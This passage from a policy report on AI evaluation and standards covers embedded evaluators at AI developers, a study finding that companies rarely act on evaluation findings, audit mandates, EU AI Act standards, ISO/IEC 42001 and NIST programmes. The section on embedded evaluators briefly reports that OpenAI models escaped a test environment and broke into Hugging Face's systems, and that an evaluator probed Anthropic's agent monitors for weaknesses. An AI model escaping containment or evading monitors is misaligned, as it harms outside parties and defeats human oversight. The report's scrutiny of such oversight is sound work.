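Other laws and proposals would limit governments' later choices further. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot, already law, that allows at most five approved organisations and gives the companies they verify some "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have CAISI license the assessors of the most advanced models and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. It would also override some state laws. Immunity might attract more firms to a risky new business, but it would remove one of the few reasons for auditors to be careful when their clients want them to be lenient.

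### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators were writing rules for yearly audits, developers began to let evaluators into their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

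In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be one of its evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better than Anthropic paying Accenture.

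The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation groups, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum also maintains AEF-1, which Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported progress relevant to most of the letter's five conditions.

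| Condition in the letter | What Anthropic has announced |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control their reports and have no other significant business with the developer | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company |
| Several organisations with different expertise and views | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in discussion |
| Public findings, with redactions only for a few stated reasons | METR will publish the results of its risk assessments |
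| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | No settled system for funding |
| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Employee-like access for a METR team |

Accenture would have difficulty meeting the first condition. In December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help clients adopt Anthropic's models, which looks like other significant business. But Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so even if it received Anthropic's whole billion in equal instalments, that would be roughly 0.3% of its revenue. It can afford to lose the evaluation contract much more easily than a small specialist could, though it may not want to annoy a partner whose products it helps to sell.

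Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who already know a developer's systems can respond faster after an incident. That familiarity also makes them hard to replace, because a new team would need months to learn the same software, pass security checks and find out whom to ask. Both sides therefore find it harder to switch when evaluators are embedded with the developer than when they test through a public interface. Hosting several teams reduces the problem, because one can take over if another leaves. It also costs more and exposes more secrets, though developers can limit what evaluators take out of the building.

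Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a right to take serious warnings to the company's board. They also want the evaluator to state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Developers could put all of this into a contract now, but they could drop it when the contract ends unless a law required them to keep it.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

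In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined what happens after an evaluation. The Harvard researchers collected 449 reports on advanced AI models, published by government institutes, universities and evaluation groups between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, 211 were negative, were about an identifiable model or developer, and concerned hazards covered by the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate response from the company.

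The study counted a response only if the company had publicly described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding, so companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings. A developer that repaired a fault quietly, or without crediting anyone, would look the same as one that did nothing. Developers may have good reasons to stay quiet about some dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The study's first author, Stephen Casper, signed the open letter and helped to write the paper on embedded assessments, so he has taken a side in this debate.

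Even so, an outsider could confirm a fix for only 25 significant risks in more than three years. Governments did not make up for this. The study found some sign of influence on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action. Publishing a result evidently does not ensure that anybody responds. No outsider can yet withdraw an AI model that fails a test in the way that browser makers could reject a bad certificate.

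Requiring the company to reply to the assessor would be an easy improvement. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the company document what it has fixed, and that the assessor then test again and keep any unresolved disputes visible in the record. They would also let an assessor conclude that it had too little evidence, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Illinois goes part of the way by requiring the report to describe material deviations.

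### Designing a test without controlling it

Besides their twelve African projects, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, and coded what each of the ten members did. In every joint test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Neither Canada nor Kenya has any documented model runs in these tests. Canada is a rich country, so poverty alone can't explain the pattern, though the records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

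The division of work may have affected quality. In the exercise on AI agents, the automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's staff, who could judge the Kiswahili answers, worked within a scoring system that others had built. The records can't show that this caused the errors, but it made it harder for the people best able to notice the errors to correct them.

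Only two of the African projects reached high independence, and neither was especially expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant, and one of its studies needed only about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti, a South African project, combined university hardware with rented computers and relied on volunteers. Researchers who designed their own tests but depended on free credits from technology companies reached only partial independence. Adan and colleagues warn that this result is partly due to their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

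Adan and colleagues treat a grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project, whereas a company can often cancel the credits it provides. By the same reasoning, an embedded evaluator is only partly independent, however good its access. It may choose every test and write the whole report, but it works on the developer's computers, in the developer's offices and only for as long as the developer agrees. A legal right of access, like the one financial inspectors have in the United States, would do more for its independence than a larger budget would.

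### Mandate now, set the rules first, or keep testing public

Supporters of an early mandate can point to the incident at Hugging Face. Developers with weak internal controls were already causing harm outside their own companies, and until Illinois acted, outside scrutiny depended on their goodwill. Guaranteed demand for audits would also encourage people to train as auditors, and the first audits would show which standards are workable. But a mandate can be improved later only if someone has the power to do it. Certificate authorities had no common minimum rules until a decade after the first compulsory audits, and Gujarat kept its distrusted pollution audits for 19 years. SB 315 names no body that can disqualify a careless auditor.

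Kalkar and colleagues want to build the institutions first. They call for a body that decides who qualifies as an assessor, an arbitrator for disputes over access, and a written plan for each evaluation before testing begins. They also worry that a system designed around catastrophes at a few large developers will neglect everyday harms, such as a flawed tool that screens job applicants. These demands are sensible, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that much of the necessary knowledge does not exist yet, and auditors will acquire some of it only by doing audits. Waiting also has a drawback, because developers are already signing contracts with evaluators of their choice. Anyone who writes the rules in 2030 will face firms that have worked on those terms for years.

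A third group would keep the testing in public hands. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as they fund other measurement, through institutes legally protected from the companies they test. It proposes special programmes to recruit and pay leading experts, whom the public sector often cannot afford. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest over fees. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough skill and speed. Public institutes can also face political pressure, and one that must please a minister isn't fully independent. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary used its results on DeepSeek to warn against foreign AI.

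A government can control who pays for tests without running them itself. It could collect a fee from every large developer, use the money to pay private auditors that it assigns, and keep a small public team to repeat some of their work. This would borrow from both Gujarat and American financial auditing, and it would leave the choice of methods open. Illinois already requires large developers to share its agency's administrative costs, so it has a way to collect the money. It could add such a fund before January 2028, while no auditor has a yearly contract to defend.

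## Documentary evidence on the bodies that write AI standards

Illinois will require AI auditors to follow best practices that nobody has yet agreed on. Standards bodies agree on such practices and write them down. They have published few AI standards so far, but one has legal effect in the European Union, and companies can pay to be certified against another.

### How a committee makes a standard

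Two committees write most of the formal standards for AI. SC 42 works for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. JTC 21 works for the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to the meetings. A standard usually goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes a subject, or the European Commission asks for a standard to support a law.
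2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies circulate the draft for comment and vote on it. In Europe this stage is called the enquiry.
4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a final vote.
5. The committee's parent body publishes the standard. European members must then adopt it as their national standard.
6. The members review it at least every five years.

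An ISO draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 participating countries vote and nine oppose the draft, it fails even though 70% support it. In the final European vote, larger countries' votes carry more weight. Abdu and Jacobs contrast ISO's strict voting rules with the rough consensus by which internet engineers make decisions.

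The committees don't pay their experts, whose employers usually cover their time and travel. Some national bodies also charge a fee to join. A large company can easily send several people to meetings for years, whereas a small charity may struggle to send one.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It requires a risk management system, for example, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law.

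After a standard is published, the European Commission checks whether it fits the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its request for the standards, the Commission describes this presumption for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity.

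Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on risk management. An authority that doubts the software has to show why it breaks the law even though the company followed the standard. A competitor that uses its own method has to prove that the method satisfies the Act. The competitor's method may be better, but defending it will take more legal and technical work, so most companies will probably choose the standard.

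The incentive is even stronger for providers of face recognition and other biometric systems. They must hire an outside assessor unless they fully apply harmonised standards, in which case they may assess their own compliance instead.

A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can end the presumption by withdrawing the standard's citation. To use this power well, the Commission needs people who can judge the text. When the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry, she asked whether the Commission had that expertise in-house. She also asked whether it would replace a deficient standard with "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission issues itself. Mozilla's failure to act on Symantec's bad audit reports is a reason to take the question about expertise seriously.

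### The law had to wait for its standards

The AI Act's standards were due by August 2025, according to the blog adamleonsmith. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two bodies adopted that October because the standards were so late. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at the enquiry, members could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

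This saves time, but companies will build their systems around the first version while the committee is still considering objections to it. By the time a second version corrects a fault, those companies may have trained staff and bought software to comply with the first.

The first standard written for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with the Act, especially Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* says the members' final vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October.

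Other important standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. Both dates fall after the end-of-2026 target. In all, JTC 21 has 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

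The duties for most high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed to delay them until standards and other support were available. Lawmakers set fixed dates instead. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for the rest, mainly AI components of regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

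The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have only three months to prepare, even with the new date. There is no evidence that anyone delayed the drafts on purpose, but companies that benefit from a later deadline have little reason to hurry a committee they sit on.

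### Who takes part, and who may read the result

CEN-CENELEC says that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. Trade unions and consumer groups can help draft standards and comment on them, but only national bodies vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. However, in early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. The count shows which groups had the resources to take part, though not who wrote which clause.

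Outsiders can't easily check this, because JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only with the participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle and that every meeting began with a reminder of the code of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman and proposed transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

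The finished standards are also hard to access without paying, because national bodies sell them to fund their work. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards that supported EU rules on toys and chemicals. The article *Is it really all about the money* recounts that the Commission refused, citing CEN's copyright. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

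In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024), because people need to be able to read standards that form part of EU law. But the court did not abolish copyright in the standards, so people who can read one still have no right to republish it or build a free checklist from its text. EN 18286 is on sale like any other standard. The European Ombudsman also notes that the court did not decide whether the public should see agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

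JTC 21 therefore combines broad participation with documents that readers must pay for, much as OSI did. Free access would help small companies and researchers find faults in a finished standard, but they would need the minutes to learn why a clause is weak and who objected to it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the firms that certify it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of training data, and the company may leave some out if it explains why.

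A company that wants a certificate hires a certification firm, which first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Certifiers follow a general standard for their trade, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and since 2025 they have also had ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the skills and time needed for AI audits. National accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. The rules for certifiers are therefore more developed than those for auditors of AI safety, who have no counterpart to ISO/IEC 42006.

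But the company still chooses and pays its certifier, as DigiNotar did, and the certifier judges how the company is run. Anthropic's certificate, announced in January 2025, shows customers that the company has a system for managing AI, but it shows very little about how a particular Claude model behaves.

Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting the international standard, so a company that sells worldwide may want to comply with both. The two overlap enough that this is manageable, but certifiers and consultants can charge for each.

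### NIST's drafts and blind tests

In March 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, started its "zero drafts" project to speed up the development of standards by writing the first version itself. NIST's *Outline* (2025) sets out a possible standard on testing AI. Anyone could comment by email, which was much easier than attending years of meetings, and the comments became public records. NIST planned to give the draft to the American committee that takes part in SC 42, after which NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

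The outline avoids prescribing particular tests because the field is "developing too rapidly". It would define terms such as "verification" and "validation" and help organisations choose tests that suit their purpose. Examples and methods would go in appendices. This makes the standard less likely to become obsolete, but a developer could follow it and still choose an easy benchmark.

NIST also took much of the document's structure from ISO/IEC 42001 and a standard for testing ordinary software. Reusing a familiar layout helps a draft get through the committee, but it can also carry over old assumptions, as happened when the CA/Browser Forum copied audit terms from one set of rules to the next.

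In July 2026 NIST started a separate programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that researchers can contribute a dataset and a task and learn from NIST how leading models perform, and that developers can submit models and compare their results with competitors'. The first tests are for models that work with both images and text, and they cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

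AITE will grow in four phases, and the first includes only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns that early results may not predict performance elsewhere and do not amount to government approval. Participation is voluntary. If a dataset is faulty, NIST can replace it without a vote by 30 countries. Replacing one would become harder if purchasing rules began to require a particular AITE score.

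### Guidance from government institutes

Government AI institutes have produced guidance faster than the formal committees. Their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the EU, the United States, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first best-practice document in 2026. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can score.

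The guidance deals with several known causes of misleading scores. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, inspect its questions where possible, and compare automatic marks with human judgements on a sample. They should always mark every model's answers in the same way. However, a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is, so evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may adjust the prompt for each model. They should record every change and its effect.

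These instructions would have made the scores from DeepSeek and CAISI easier to compare, but the guidance leaves out much of what matters for advanced systems, including how to build a new test, interpret the results, try to break a model's safeguards and measure how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing AI agents. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

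The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on testing, and takes three of its design principles from it: comparability, realistic conditions and cost control. Institutes from ten governments have thus endorsed ideas that NIST had issued only as a first public draft. The ideas are sensible and no one has to follow the guidance, but NIST will find it harder to change the draft's terms if evaluators in other countries have already learned them.

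### Do company tests deserve the authority of standards?

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies present their own evaluations as though they were standards. They call this the "standards metaphor". A documentary standard has authority because relevant experts agreed on it through a recognised procedure, whereas a company can publish a benchmark without consulting anyone, including the people its product might harm.

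On this account, comparing evaluations to standards makes the evaluations seem less arbitrary in three ways. People think of standards as neutral, so the scores look objective. Standards come from experts, so a test labeled "fairness" seems to measure fairness. And standards apply to everyone, so people assume the test works equally well for all groups. Authority then shifts from specialists in areas such as civil rights or consumer protection to specialists in AI. For example, OpenAI describes itself as a leader in safety and cites its own work on child safety, bias and elections.

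Governments blur the distinction too. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although evaluations are central to its work.

Abdu and Jacobs also think that the comparison can put industry expertise at the centre and delay binding rules. They see this in the testimony of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with car and aircraft testing, and asked for money for measurement research. But Amodei may have been right about the science, since NIST later gave a similar reason for not prescribing tests.

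They propose agreeing on standards first and then designing evaluations to check them, with the public represented at both stages. They admit that standards committees have problems too, since large companies can push for complicated standards that small competitors can't afford to meet, or fund the research a committee relies on. The essay shows how companies and officials talk about evaluations, but does not measure whether this language changed any policy.

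*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) is much more optimistic about private standards. Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards, written by companies, academics and civil society together, would govern AI better than traditional regulation. In their view, the people closest to the technology would write the standards, several standards could compete, and the best could spread across borders. They accept that companies may capture the process or ignore the standards. They call private standards a "second-best" solution and say that critics should compare them with real governments, not ideal ones.

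This is a fair test, but the European case weakens two of their arguments. Standards can compete only if companies are free to choose between them, and a presumption of conformity gives one standard a large advantage. The process can also be slow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average, and that the Commission wants to cut this to four. SWE-bench Verified lasted eighteen months before OpenAI rejected it, so two benchmarks with that lifespan could go out of use, one after the other, before a committee on the four-year schedule had approved either.

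Abdu and Jacobs note that small groups of companies began to write standards in the 1980s and saved time by consulting fewer people. Mueller and Yoo could cite these groups as evidence that private standards need not be slow, but the groups lack some of the broad participation that Mueller and Yoo count as an advantage. The Commission's October proposal faces a similar trade-off, since it would let other standards organisations contribute and would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications.

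### How would anyone know that a standard works?

Standards bodies can count how many companies adopt a standard, but they rarely find out whether it made products safer. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) finds very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their aims, and almost none for new technologies. One reason is that people often treat publishing the standard as the goal.

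Lane proposes that a committee state in advance what its standard should change, how, and what data would show it. Evaluators would then compare the change at companies that adopt the standard with the change at companies that do not, as researchers did with XBRL.

Even this comparison might be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to adopt a standard. Lane also warns that a measure that suits one industry may not suit another, and that products often follow several standards at once. A randomised trial would deal with some of these problems but could be expensive. The report offers a plan for discussion, has no results yet, and does not represent NIST's policy.

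The EU could try something like this, but only for a short time. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will face the new duties on the same day in December 2027, and the presumption will push most of them towards the same standards, leaving few companies for comparison. Researchers could still compare them with providers of AI in regulated products, whose duties start later, although a medical device and a hiring tool are hard to compare. They would also need to measure error rates before December 2027, since nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

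### Fixing a process or fixing a test

Standards such as EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 specify a process for how a company should organise its work. Other standards could specify a test, including the tasks and the score needed to pass.

| | Standard that fixes a process | Standard that fixes a test |
|---|---|---|
| Example | EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001 | A rule requiring a set score on SWE-bench Verified |
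| How quickly it becomes outdated | Slowly, because it names few technical details | Possibly within months |
| How people discover a fault | An incident, or a study like the one Lane proposes | Models all score near the top, or someone audits the questions |
| What replacing it involves | Retraining staff and certifiers, and rewriting procedures and contracts | Running a new test, plus a committee vote or change in the law |
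| Who might resist | Certifiers, consultants and companies that already comply | Companies with good scores |

A process standard would probably be harder to undo than a benchmark, because its faults are less visible and professions learn to work with it. Browser makers still use the audit schemes of 2000 despite the failures at DigiNotar and Symantec, whereas OpenAI dropped two benchmarks in five months. The Commission could withdraw its citation of EN 18286 in a single decision, but companies would still have the staff, software and habits built around it.

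A test in a cited standard could do more damage in the short term, because developers would aim at the required score while the committee worked on a replacement. A standard could avoid this by requiring companies to justify their choice of tests and publish the settings, and by listing acceptable tests in a separate document with an expiry date. A bad test would then lapse unless somebody renewed the list, even if the committee had not yet agreed on a better one.
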